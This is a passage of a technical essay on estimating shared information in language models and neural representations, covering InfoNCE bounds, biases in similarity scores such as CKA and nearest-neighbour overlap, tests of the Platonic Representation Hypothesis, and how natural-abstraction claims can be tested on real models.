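The true distribution of human text is unknown, and a language model only approximates it. When a model itself writes a text Z in response to a context X, p(z|x) is exact because it is the distribution that produced the text. This requires using the probabilities after any adjustments made during sampling, such as a change of temperature, which controls how random the output is. The average of −log p(z|x) over sampled responses is then an unbiased estimate of H(Z|X), and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) sets out this standard result. If −log p(z|x) has a standard deviation of 30 bits, 1,000 responses give a standard error of about 1 bit. The theorem on lower bounds doesn't apply here because it assumes that only the samples are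 available.

Without these probabilities, one has to estimate entropy by counting sequences in the text. Scharringhausen (2026), in *Entropy in Large Language Models*, did this for sequences of up to six symbols, using about 100 million words of essays from 18 models. The estimates were about 0.6 bits per word, compared with 0.7 for written American English. But Scharringhausen acknowledges that the samples were too small for sequences of this length, and at the highest temperature the estimated entropy was negative, which is impossible.

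Estimating the mutual information also requires p(z), the average of p(z|x) over every context that could have come before the text. This average depends on which contexts it includes. Oyama and colleagues distinguish an average over a reference set of prompts from an average over prompts the model would write. They approximate the second with the probability the model gives a response after an empty prompt.

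An upper bound is fairly easy to obtain. Any model q of the responses has a code length at least as large as H(Z), so

I(X;Z) ≤ L_q(Z) − H(Z|X)

The second term is now exact, and the error in the first can only make the difference too large. If a model's summaries of documents take 150 bits to store under q, and their entropy given the document is 90 bits, then a summary contains at most 60 bits about its document, apart from sampling error. The empty-prompt probability can serve as q, but only for responses the model wrote. Oyama and colleagues used it on responses from existing datasets, so their estimates are not upper bounds.

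Lower bounds are still limited by the number of contexts. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, study systems in which a small model summarises a document for a larger one. To estimate how much information a summary z contains about its document x₁, they replace p(z) with an average over N documents, including x₁:

Î = average of log [ p(z|x₁) / ((1/N) Σⱼ p(z|xⱼ)) ]

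This estimator is InfoNCE with the model's own log-probability as the critic. Its average is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information and can't exceed log N, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 documents. He et al. call the estimator unbiased, but it must be too low on average whenever the true value is above log N.

If x₁ is left out of the average, the estimated information is instead too high on average, because of the same logarithm that biases MINE. *ML-PWS* (2025) describes the same bias for recordings of neurons, and corrects it by repeating the estimate with different numbers of samples, M, and extrapolating against 1/M. For long texts, though, the two versions can differ greatly. If a summary has a probability of 2⁻⁹⁰ given its own document and about 2⁻²⁵⁰ given any of 1,000 others, including x₁ gives 10 bits and leaving it out gives 160. For the two to agree, the sample would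 have to include other documents that could plausibly have led to the same summary, and the number of documents this takes grows exponentially with the mutual information. A trained q will usually give a better upper bound.

The cap is harmless if the question is only about a fixed set of N equally likely documents, because the average over all of them is exactly p(z). But as with the fixed set of images discussed earlier, the result doesn't apply to documents outside the set.

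On clinical reports, the estimates of He and colleagues levelled off for the largest summarising models in two of the three families they tested, and on financial filings they levelled off at about 3 billion parameters. Once the estimate levels off, it can't show whether a larger model's summaries contain more information. He and colleagues report that a model with 7 billion parameters conveyed 5.5 times as many bits per token as one with 1.5 billion, but its summaries were 4.6 times shorter. If both figures describe the same summaries, the larger model conveyed only about 1.2 times as much information per summary.

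Most of their estimates also use probabilities from a different model of 7 to 8 billion parameters, because models with 1 to 3 billion sometimes gave high probabilities to nonsense. The lower bound still holds on average, since InfoNCE is valid with any critic. He and colleagues also replace negative estimates with zero, which can push values near zero too high. The upper bound no longer holds, because H(Z|X) is not exact and the calculation is again a difference of two code lengths.

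## Similarity scores as substitutes for shared information

Researchers who compare real networks often report a similarity score instead of estimating mutual information. They run two models on the same inputs, record a layer's activations from each, and compute how closely the two sets of vectors match. This takes seconds and needs no critic or density model. But these scores don't measure mutual information, and some are high even for unrelated data.

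### Three scores

Let X and Y be the two models' activation matrices, with one row for each of n inputs, one column for each unit, and each column's mean subtracted.

**Canonical correlation.** Find the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly, and call their correlation ρ₁. Repeat the search among sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones to get ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on. A common summary is the average square, where d is the number of columns in the narrower table:

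R² = (1/d) Σ ρᵢ²

**Centred kernel alignment (CKA).** For each model, compute the inner product of every pair of inputs' vectors, which gives an n × n table of similarities. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two models' tables. It can also be computed from the columns:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a table's squared entries.

**Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN).** For each input i, let N_X(i) and N_Y(i) be its k nearest neighbours in the two models. The score is the average share of neighbours that the models have in common:

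mKNN = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

All three run from 0 to 1, but they respond differently when one model's activations change.

| Change to one model's activations | Mutual information | Canonical correlations | CKA | mKNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Stretching some coordinates | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Invertible nonlinear scrambling | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |

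Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed CKA for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They consider its sensitivity to stretching an advantage because networks that start from different random weights develop similar high-variance directions, and a score that ignores scale misses this similarity.

### When a score converts to bits

If X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the canonical correlations determine the mutual information exactly, by the formula −½ Σ log₂(1 − ρᵢ²) from earlier sections. The formula requires every correlation, not just R², the average of their squares. Suppose each model has 100 coordinates and R² is 0.01. If every ρᵢ² is 0.01, the models share 0.7 bits. If one ρᵢ² is 0.9999 and the rest are zero, they share 6.6 bits.

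The average does give a minimum for Gaussian data, since spreading the correlation evenly gives the smallest total:

I(X;Y) ≥ −(d/2) log₂(1 − R²)

With 1,000 coordinates and an R² of 0.1, the minimum is 76 bits.

Without the Gaussian assumption, the formula can overestimate or underestimate shared information. If two units both copy the same fair coin toss, their correlation is 1 and the formula gives infinity, but they share only 1 bit. In the earlier example, a Gaussian number and the same number with a random sign have zero correlation, so the formula gives zero even though they share a lot of information.

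The formula also needs the true correlations, and sample correlations are too high. For unrelated Gaussian data, the average R² in a sample is d/(n − 1) when both models have d coordinates and d is less than n. With 1,000 coordinates and 10,000 inputs this is 0.1, so the formula would give at least 76 bits for two models that share no information. Kornblith and colleagues prove a more general limit: if every invertible linear map leaves a score unchanged, the score is the same for all representations with at least as many independent directions as there are inputs.

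### Information without similarity, and similarity without information

Two models' representations can contain the same information and still have a low CKA. Let X have 100 independent coordinates of variance 1, and let Y be the same vector with one coordinate multiplied by 100. Each determines the other, and every canonical correlation is 1, but the true CKA is 0.10 because the stretched coordinate accounts for nearly all of the inner products in Y.

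A nonlinear recoding can remove the remaining similarity. For a fixed set of 1,024 images, the second model could represent each image with the vector that the first model uses for some other image, chosen at random. If all the vectors are different, each model's vector still identifies the image, so the two models share the full 10 bits. But mKNN falls to about 0.01, its value for unrelated data.

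Conversely, two models can have a high CKA while sharing little information. Suppose each model has one unit that is +10 for photographs and −10 for drawings, which are equally common, and 999 units of noise with variance 1, independent of the other model. The models share exactly 1 bit, and their true CKA is 10,000/10,999, or 0.91. The shared unit has only 9% of each model's total variance, but CKA depends on squared variances, so a few high-variance directions can determine it.

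Neighbour overlap has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a test set has 11 pictures from each of 93 categories, and both models keep each category in a tight cluster but place pictures within it at random. In both models, each picture's ten nearest neighbours are then the other ten pictures in its category. The overlap score is therefore 1, the maximum, although the models share only the category, which is 6.5 bits of information.

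### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis as first stated

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect different networks to converge on one statistical model of reality: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few tasks, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks are biased towards simple solutions.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using mKNN with k = 10. Models that did well on more of 19 other classification tasks agreed more with each other. The researchers then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, giving the image to the vision model and the caption to the language model. They scored every pair of layers and reported the highest value.

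Language models that predicted text better had higher scores against the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. The highest score was only 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten neighbours. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates poor alignment or strong alignment plus noise.

In the idealised world described earlier, image models and text models both learn inner products equal to pointwise mutual information plus a constant. Subtracting the mean removes the constant, so CKA between any two such models would be exactly 1.

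As a check on real data, Huh and colleagues built one map of colours from how often the colours occur together in photographs, and another from language models. Both resembled a map of how people perceive colours. Huh and colleagues present pointwise mutual information as only one candidate for what models converge to.

The theory therefore predicts agreement about all pairs of inputs, but their main measurements cover only near neighbours. When they first tried CKA, they found only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict, because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

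### What unrelated data score

Suppose X and Y are independent, each with n rows and d columns, and every entry is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1. Their CKA should ideally be zero. The value it actually takes follows from counting entries:

1. Each entry of XᵀY is a sum of n products with mean 0 and variance 1, so its expected square is n. There are d² entries, which gives ‖XᵀY‖² ≈ nd².
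2. XᵀX has d diagonal entries close to n and about d² others with an expected square of n. This gives ‖XᵀX‖² ≈ dn² + d²n = nd(n + d), and the same holds for Y.
3. The ratio is nd² / [nd(n + d)], so CKA ≈ d/(n + d).

When d equals n, unrelated data score 0.5. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) uses a slightly more exact approximation that also covers unequal widths. For equal widths, it gives d/(n + d + 1).

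The table shows the baselines for 1,024 inputs, the number in the test on images and captions.

| Coordinates in each model | CKA of unrelated data | mKNN of unrelated data, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

CKA rises with width because a random vector of large width d has an inner product of about d with itself but only about √d with another random vector. Both models' similarity matrices therefore have large diagonals, which match regardless of what the models represent. Debiased CKA removes the diagonal's contribution.

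The mKNN baseline doesn't depend on width. For unrelated models, each of a point's k neighbours in one model has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among the point's k neighbours in the other, so the expected score is also k/(n − 1).

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so for such data the calculation uses an effective dimension in place of d. The effective dimension is the square of the total variance, divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal components. If a layer with 4,096 units has an effective dimension of 50, the baseline is about 0.05 instead of 0.80. Researchers therefore have to measure the size of the error for each pair of models.

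Murphy and colleagues showed that the bias in ordinary CKA can be large in practice. They compared two image networks with recordings of human brain activity for the same pictures. With magnetoencephalography (MEG), ordinary CKA was the same whether or not the recordings were matched to the right pictures. With functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), correct matching raised it only slightly. Debiased CKA was zero for mismatched recordings and slightly positive for correctly matched fMRI.

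*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that width also inflates CKA between related models. If half the variance of every coordinate is shared, the true CKA is 0.25, but for a fixed number of inputs the measured value approaches 1 as the models get wider.

Searching for the most similar pair of layers adds another error. Two models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean if the scores were independent and normally distributed. The similarity between neighbouring layers reduces this effect, but deeper models still get more chances at a high score. Since more capable models tend to be both wider and deeper, both errors can look like convergence.

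### Calibration against shuffled data

Gröger and colleagues correct both errors with one procedure:

1. Score every pair of layers and keep the highest value, s.
2. Shuffle which caption goes with which image, using the same shuffle for every layer, and find the highest value again. Repeat this 200 to 500 times.
3. Let τ be the 95th percentile of all these values, including s.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

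After calibration, a raw CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25, and an mKNN of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14. If the models are unrelated, the calibrated score is above zero at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the activations.

Calibrating a similarity score doesn't turn it into an estimate of mutual information. For a fixed set of images, shuffling preserves all 10 bits of shared information and destroys only the similarity, like the scrambling in the earlier example.

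Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of images and captions with all 204 pairings of 12 language models and 17 vision models. The table shows the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models. CKNNA is a version of CKA restricted to near neighbours.

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
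| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

They conclude that global convergence largely disappears but convergence of local neighbourhoods remains. They call the second claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Comparing video models with language models gave a similar result, although the trend in mKNN was clear only for the larger video models.

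The evidence against global convergence is weaker than the evidence for local convergence. A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and the correlations are uncertain because the 204 pairs contain only 12 different language models. Most of the increase with capability disappeared, but all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on the global measures. With at most 8,192 coordinates and only 1,024 inputs, the threshold for CKA can be high enough to hide a modest increase, so a test with many more images would be more sensitive.

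Huh and colleagues' main evidence also holds after calibration, because it came from mKNN, the score that calibration barely changes. They had reported only a very weak trend in CKA. Gröger and colleagues describe their result as refining the Platonic hypothesis, not refuting it. Models that agreed on the full geometry would also agree on neighbourhoods, so the local result is consistent with agreement on the full geometry but doesn't establish it.

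### Which points are related, and how far apart they are

CKA and mKNN differ in two ways. CKA covers all pairs of inputs and depends on the size of their similarities, while mKNN covers only near neighbours and ignores how near they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences.

Their global measure that ignores distances is the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n points with the smallest total length. After calibration, this score was significant for all 204 pairs and generally rose with capability. Its rank correlation with mKNN across the pairs was 0.97.

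They then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that depends on how well the two models agree on its length:

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

Here D_X and D_Y are a link's lengths in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model, and τ now sets the tolerance. The table shows how much of the calibrated score remained and the weight of a link whose two lengths differ by 10%.

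| τ | Weight at a 10% difference | Neighbour score remaining | Spanning-tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 6% | 6% |

A stricter tolerance lowers every weight, so some decline is inevitable. More informatively, both measures also increased less with capability as the tolerance tightened. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them.

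The finding about distances seems sound. It agrees with a test by Gröger and colleagues, in which a version of CKA that depends on exact distances between very close points fell to about zero after calibration. The claim of global convergence is less secure because a minimum spanning tree mostly reflects local structure. It always links each point to its nearest neighbour, and each link can do this for at most two points, so more than half of its links join nearest neighbours. This could explain much of the 0.97 correlation with mKNN. You and colleagues acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

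### The convergence claim that survives

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original. On about a thousand captioned Wikipedia images, more capable language models agree more with vision models about which items are most alike, though even the best-matched pairs of models disagree about most of an item's nearest neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, a 2026 paper, argues that alignment probably depends on the test data as well as the models, so the result may not carry over to other inputs. It also notes that researchers have not agreed on what the representations are supposed to converge to.

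Agreement above the shuffled baseline also does not always come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Width could account for part of the 0.864. Two untrained networks that read the same text can also be similar because random layers preserve some of the text's structure, and the shuffled baseline would not correct for that similarity. Comparisons between models that receive the same input therefore need untrained models as a second baseline. This is less of a problem when one model receives images and the other receives captions, because their inputs differ.

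*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similarity based on covariance cannot settle what a representation is about. If a unit responds to dogs and also to some foxes, its statistics alone don't determine whether it represents "dog" or "dog or fox". Two models could share this ambiguity, so the objection would apply even if their representations agreed perfectly. The paper also offers a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations.

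A significant similarity score shows only that I(T_A;T_B) is above zero, which is unsurprising for images and their captions. Neighbour structure can, however, provide a lower bound in bits. One could set aside 500 image–caption pairs as references, then describe each new image by its similarity to the 500 reference images in the vision model, and each new caption by its similarity to the 500 reference captions in the language model. The correlation between the two lists of 500 numbers can serve as the critic in InfoNCE. The average InfoNCE estimate on new pairs would be a valid lower bound on the mutual information between the two models' activations, though it cannot exceed the log of the batch size.

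## What a test of an abstraction claim on a real model can establish

Suppose someone claims that a language model sorts documents into 50 kinds, such as recipes, contracts and match reports, and that this label is a natural latent for the passages of a document. Any one passage should then determine the label, and two passages should share no information beyond it. A researcher can test both conditions on a million documents not used in training, but without further assumptions the test can only confirm the first and only refute the second.

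The researcher takes two passages from each document and runs them through the model separately, because otherwise the activations for the second passage could contain information copied from the first. X₁ and X₂ are one layer's activations for the two passages, averaged over tokens. The label Λ is a fixed function of X₁, such as the nearest of 50 cluster centres found on other documents, so one of the two redundancy errors, H(Λ|X₁), is exactly zero.

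### Confirming redundancy

The other redundancy error is H(Λ|X₂). To bound it, the researcher trains a classifier, again on other documents, to predict the label from X₂, and measures its average cross-entropy loss on the million held-out ones. On average this loss is at least H(Λ|X₂), so a low loss shows that the error is small.

As with language models' code lengths, mixing in a small uniform guess limits the loss on any single document. A weight of 1 in 20,000 caps it at 20 bits and adds less than 0.0001 bits to the average. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin, at 99% confidence, of

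20 × √(ln 100 / 2,000,000) = 0.03 bits

If the average loss is 0.40 bits, H(Λ|X₂) is at most 0.43 bits, compared with a maximum possible value of log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits. The calculation makes no assumption about how the activations are distributed or how many coordinates they have, but it does assume that the documents are independent draws from one collection. If every document appeared in ten copies, the 0.03-bit margin would rise to about 0.1 bits.

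The researcher can also try many candidate labels on the same documents. A margin of 0.048 bits covers 1,000 candidates at once. But a constant label would also pass the test, so the label has to vary. If its 50 values are equally common, the two passages share at least 5.64 − 0.43 = 5.2 bits.

A high loss doesn't refute redundancy, because no sample of continuous activations can rule out a better classifier.

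### Refuting mediation

The mediation error is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the information the passages still share once the label is known. To look for it, the researcher trains a critic to distinguish two kinds of pair: two passages from the same document, and two passages from different documents with the same label. Suppose that on held-out pairs it accepts 80% of the real ones and 5% of the others. By the data processing inequality, the mediation error is at least

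0.8 log₂(0.8/0.05) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.95) = 2.75 bits

With half of the documents supplying real pairs and the other half supplying mismatched ones, sampling error lowers this to about 2.7 bits at 99% confidence. The label is therefore not a good mediator. Because Λ is a function of X₁, the chain rule gives

I(X₁;X₂) = I(Λ;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ)

The first term can't exceed 5.64 bits, so the label accounts for at most 68% of what the passages share.

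I expect nearly any 50-value label to fail as a mediator between two passages of ordinary text. Passages from the same document also share names, spelling and an author, and a mediating latent would have to encode all of these.

An abstraction could consist of 120 yes-or-no features instead of one label. A researcher could still test for redundancy, with a margin of about 3.6 bits if each feature's loss is capped at 20 bits. But they couldn't certify that the features contain 120 bits, because distribution-free methods can certify at most about 47 bits from a million samples.

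If the critic does no better than chance, mediation may hold, or the critic may have missed a dependence. Because of the impossibility results described earlier, we can't tell which from samples of continuous activations.

### What redundancy guarantees without mediation

Confirming redundancy is useful even if the label fails mediation. Let M be any other variable that makes the two passages independent, such as the topic, author and style in some reader's account of the document. Then X₂ tells us nothing more about Λ once M is known, so

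H(Λ|M) = H(Λ|M,X₂) ≤ H(Λ|X₂) ≤ 0.43 bits

Any complete account of what the passages have in common therefore nearly determines the label, whatever concepts it uses. If M mediates only approximately, its own mediation error adds to the bound. Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise a closely related result that lowers the bound in their coin example from 0.12 bits to 0.058 bits.

The result also carries over from the activations to the text. A passage determines its activations, so a label that can be predicted from X₂ can be predicted from the second passage, and the passages also share any information that their activations share beyond the label. This matters because a human reader has beliefs about text but usually none about a layer's activations.

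The reader and the model still have to agree on the probabilities of the text, and a person and a language model certainly don't agree exactly. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge having no general robustness result for agents who agree only approximately, although they mention some ways around the problem.

### Which claims samples can settle

The same reasoning applies to the other abstraction claims. The table is for a million independent samples from an unknown distribution, with continuous activations in every row but the last.

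| Claim | Can samples confirm it? | Can samples refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| One passage determines a label with few values | Yes, with a good classifier | No |
| Two passages are independent given the label | No | Yes, with a good critic |
| A model's activations determine a human concept | Yes, with a good classifier | No |
| Two models share at least a few bits | Yes, with a good critic | No, unless the inputs hold less |
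| Two models share hundreds of bits | No | No, unless the inputs hold less |
| A layer with rounded activations keeps only a few bits about its input | Yes, with a short code length | Yes, with a lower bound on entropy |

The exception for inputs follows from the data processing inequality. If a caption takes 60 bits to store on average, a text model's activations for it can't share more than 60 bits of information with anything.

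Certifying 200 bits for natural inputs would take about 10²⁹ samples. This limit doesn't apply if the researcher generates the content and so knows its entropy. Suppose each prompt contains 50 random letters, which hold 235 bits. If a decoder can recover the letters from each model's activations with a total cross-entropy of at most 10 bits, the two models share at least 235 − 10 − 10 = 215 bits. This bound would be valid, but it would show only that both models remember the letters, not that they share an abstraction.

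To show that a layer lost information during training, we need a lower bound on its information at an earlier checkpoint that exceeds an upper bound at a later one. With a million natural inputs and rounded activations, the lower bound can't exceed about 47 bits. The layer would therefore have to carry less than that at the later checkpoint, which is unlikely for a layer that a language model uses to predict text.

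### The 2023 critique

The worked test specifies the variables, the latent and the errors. In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a critique of Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, arguing that much of it lacked this precision. They thought abstraction was an important topic for alignment, but found the main claims too loosely stated and several unsupported by the theorems. They divided the hypothesis into nine narrower claims, one of which is that the space of natural abstractions is roughly discrete. They added that there had been no major experiments in the nearly two years since Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis.

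Three of their objections affect what a test would measure:

- **Encoding.** Two systems could have the same abstraction in the information-theoretic sense while translation between them is computationally infeasible, as with the encrypted data mentioned earlier.
- **Choice of variables.** Suppose two particles are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. Either position then reveals the sign. If one describes the same system by its centre of mass and the distance vector between the particles, the distance no longer reveals it.
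- **Infinite limits.** The telephone theorem describes what remains infinitely far away, but most useful abstractions matter at moderate distances. A gear's speed is relevant to someone standing nearby and irrelevant in another galaxy.

A commenter raised a further difficulty. The hypothesis concerns "most" cognitive systems, so its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as one of the exceptions.

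Wentworth agreed with the objections about encoding and infinite limits, and said he was working on both. He also accepted that he had overstated one claim about low-dimensional summaries. He rejected the objection about variables, arguing that physics is local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world, and that nobody would choose variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space. The critics replied that the centre of mass is a reasonable variable that mixes distant particles. On precision, Wentworth argued that it's a mistake to formalise an idea before finding the right form for it. He said his experiments were meant for learning quickly rather than producing defensible proof.

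The objection about infinite limits is now much weaker. According to *The Plan − 2024 Update*, the biggest problem with the earlier mathematics was that it handled approximation badly, and natural latents "basically solved" this. The two conditions now have finite errors in bits, which makes the worked test possible.

The dispute about variables matters for neural networks. Wentworth's defence is reasonable when X₁ and X₂ are two passages of a document, because those are separate stretches of text, but it fails when they are two halves of the units in a layer. For example, two independent Gaussian units with variances of 1 and 0.01 share no information. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes them share 2.3 bits, although the next layer could undo the rotation and compute the same thing as before. A natural latent between groups of units may therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

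### Measurements so far

No published experiment appears to have measured both natural latent conditions, in bits, on a trained network. The closest calculation, in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, uses an artificial Gaussian distribution. A hidden number θ has variance 1, and each of 24 observed variables equals θ plus independent noise with standard deviation 0.5.

The post describes how to construct a latent without knowing θ, by redrawing each of the 24 observed variables from its distribution given the other 23 and taking the 24 new values together as the latent. If any good natural latent exists, this one should also be fairly good. Its redundancy errors are of the looser kind described earlier.

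| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error, one variable known (bits) | Redundancy error, 23 variables known (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ itself | 0 | 2.139 | 0.030 |
| Resampled variables | 0.001 | 2.131 | 0.030 |

The construction nearly matches the true hidden variable. Neither is a good natural latent for the 24 separate variables, because one noisy reading gives much less information about θ than all of them together. The post's theorem rules out any latent for which nine times the mediation error plus seven times the redundancy error is below the 2.13 bits.

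Putting the variables into two groups of 12 reduces the redundancy error for θ to 0.49 bits, and the groups share 2.3 bits of information. A test on a real model would also require choosing the group size, since two long passages will usually determine a label better than two sentences.

The resampling step is simple linear algebra for a Gaussian distribution, but for activations it would require an accurate model of each group of variables given the others. Errors in that model would affect the result.

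*Appendix Natural Abstractions*, the appendix to the 2023 critique, quotes Wentworth's account of two less formal tests. He and Jeffery Andrade tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells on a grid, and this "basically did not work". Calculating "local" abstractions in an image-generating network worked "quite well", but he hadn't written up either experiment.

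In an online comment, Wentworth describes what seems to be the image experiment. He measured how each part of a generated image responds to small changes in the network's input. Parts that weren't adjacent depended strongly on the same few input directions and were otherwise roughly independent, which resembles redundancy and mediation. He also found that two separately trained networks roughly agreed on the ways a given image could vary. He called the work rough heuristic testing, and it didn't measure error in bits. He reports about the same degree of success in newer experiments on image generators, which have a more demanding goal, such as moving one person's head without changing anything else.

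The critics proposed their own experiment on MNIST digits. A network would learn a latent from each image that makes the pixels independent of one another while storing as little as possible about the image. If the theory is right, the latent might record the digit and the handwriting style, and it should record only the style if every image showed the same digit. They warned that the calculation might be intractable, partly because the objective has a separate mutual information term for each of the 784 pixels. One also can't certify from samples that those terms are near zero unless the pixels are rounded to black or white and the latent has few possible values.

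More recent plans don't put bit-valued tests on networks first. The 2024 update proposes to get feedback by building a product for users, and *The Plan − 2025 Update* by checking the mathematics against many ordinary physical systems.

### Assuming that few variables matter

If we assume that whatever the passages share beyond the label lies in a few dimensions, a critic trained on enough data should find it. A low estimate would then be evidence that the passages share little beyond the label, which could support mediation, though not certify it.

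The earlier checks, such as longer critic vectors, subsamples and planted signals, also apply here. They are good at exposing a bad estimate, but they won't reveal many weak variables.

The detection formula of Abdelaleem and colleagues can be used to estimate how much shared information a critic could miss. If the passages share 1,000 equally weak Gaussian variables besides the label, a critic trained on one label at a time, with about 20,000 documents per label, could miss about 14 bits in total. A critic trained on all million documents together could miss only about 0.35 bits, but this assumes that the same variables matter for every label.

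### What a limited predictor can extract

A second approach changes the quantity. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, defined V-information, which counts only what a chosen family V of predictors can use:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can achieve when given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without X. If the family includes every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information.

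With a smaller family of predictors, V-information can differ from mutual information. Let X be two independent fair bits and let Y record whether they differ. X determines Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected log loss than chance, so the linear V-information is zero. If the next layer computes Y in a single unit, the linear V-information rises to 1 bit. Processing can therefore increase V-information, unlike mutual information. This addresses the critics' objection about encoding, since encrypted content adds no V-information for a family that can't decrypt it.

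V-information can also be bounded from both sides. In the worked test, let the family be linear classifiers whose weights are limited so that no loss exceeds 20 bits. The best classifier in this family has nearly the same average loss on a million training documents as on the whole population. The fitted classifier's training loss is no higher, because fitting a linear classifier reliably finds the minimum. The training loss minus 0.03 bits is therefore a lower bound on H_V(Λ|X₂), and the held-out loss plus 0.03 bits is an upper bound. With a training loss of 1.90 bits and a held-out loss of 1.93 bits, H_V(Λ|X₂) lies between 1.87 and 1.96 bits with 98% confidence.

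The researcher could then refute the claim that a linear classifier can read the label from the second passage with an error below 1 bit. This method could never refute a claim of ordinary redundancy. But a small neural network might succeed where every linear classifier fails, so the answer depends on the family of classifiers chosen. The proof that any mediator nearly determines the label also no longer applies, because it relies on properties of ordinary entropy.

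A similar disagreement arose over probing, in which researchers train a classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's activations. Many preferred simple probes because they feared a powerful one would learn the task itself. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that to estimate mutual information, researchers should use the best probe available, because it gives the tightest bound. They also argued that finding part-of-speech information in a model is unsurprising, since by the data processing inequality, activations can't contain more information about a property than the sentence does. They proposed comparing representations with a simpler control instead.

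I think powerful and limited probes are both useful, but for different questions. A powerful probe is appropriate for testing whether a concept can be recovered from activations at all. When people claim that a network has formed an abstraction, they usually also mean that the concept has become easier to use. To test that, one should compare the losses of the same limited probe on the activations and on the raw text.

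### Transfer and intervention

One can also test some consequences of an abstraction claim without estimating information. For example, a concept should still apply when the data change. Suppose that legal content and formal style are both present or both absent in 95% of the documents in the original collection. If each is present in half of the documents, knowing one leaves only 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the other, so a feature that tracks style could pass as one that tracks legal content. A second collection, in which half of the formal documents have nothing to do with law, would distinguish the two features.

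*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) uses a controlled version of this problem. Four known concepts determine each text, and the researchers increase the correlation between pairs of concepts in the data used to train a feature-finding method. They then check whether the features it extracts from a language model's activations follow the true concepts or only the correlation. This design requires knowing the true concepts, and nobody knows them for the 50 labels in the worked test. One can still construct a collection in which suspected confounds vary independently and measure the classifier's loss again.

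Neither prediction nor transfer shows that the model uses the label. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) separates three questions: whether a compact state is enough to predict what the model will do, whether changing that state selectively controls later computation, and whether the unmodified model normally uses that state. A short code may predict behaviour because it correlates with something else the model uses. Changing activations may steer a model through directions it does not ordinarily use.

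For the worked test, the researcher could give the model a contract, replace the part of its activations that encodes the label with the corresponding part from a recipe, and let it continue the text. If the label matters, the continuation should look more like a recipe, while unrelated content, such as people's names, stays the same. Random changes of equal size provide a baseline. To learn whether the model normally relies on this part, the researcher would also have to block it during ordinary reading and compare the effect with blocking other parts at the same depth. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* warns that without matched controls, an apparent effect could reflect how deep in the network the change was made, or how easily any activations there can alter the output.
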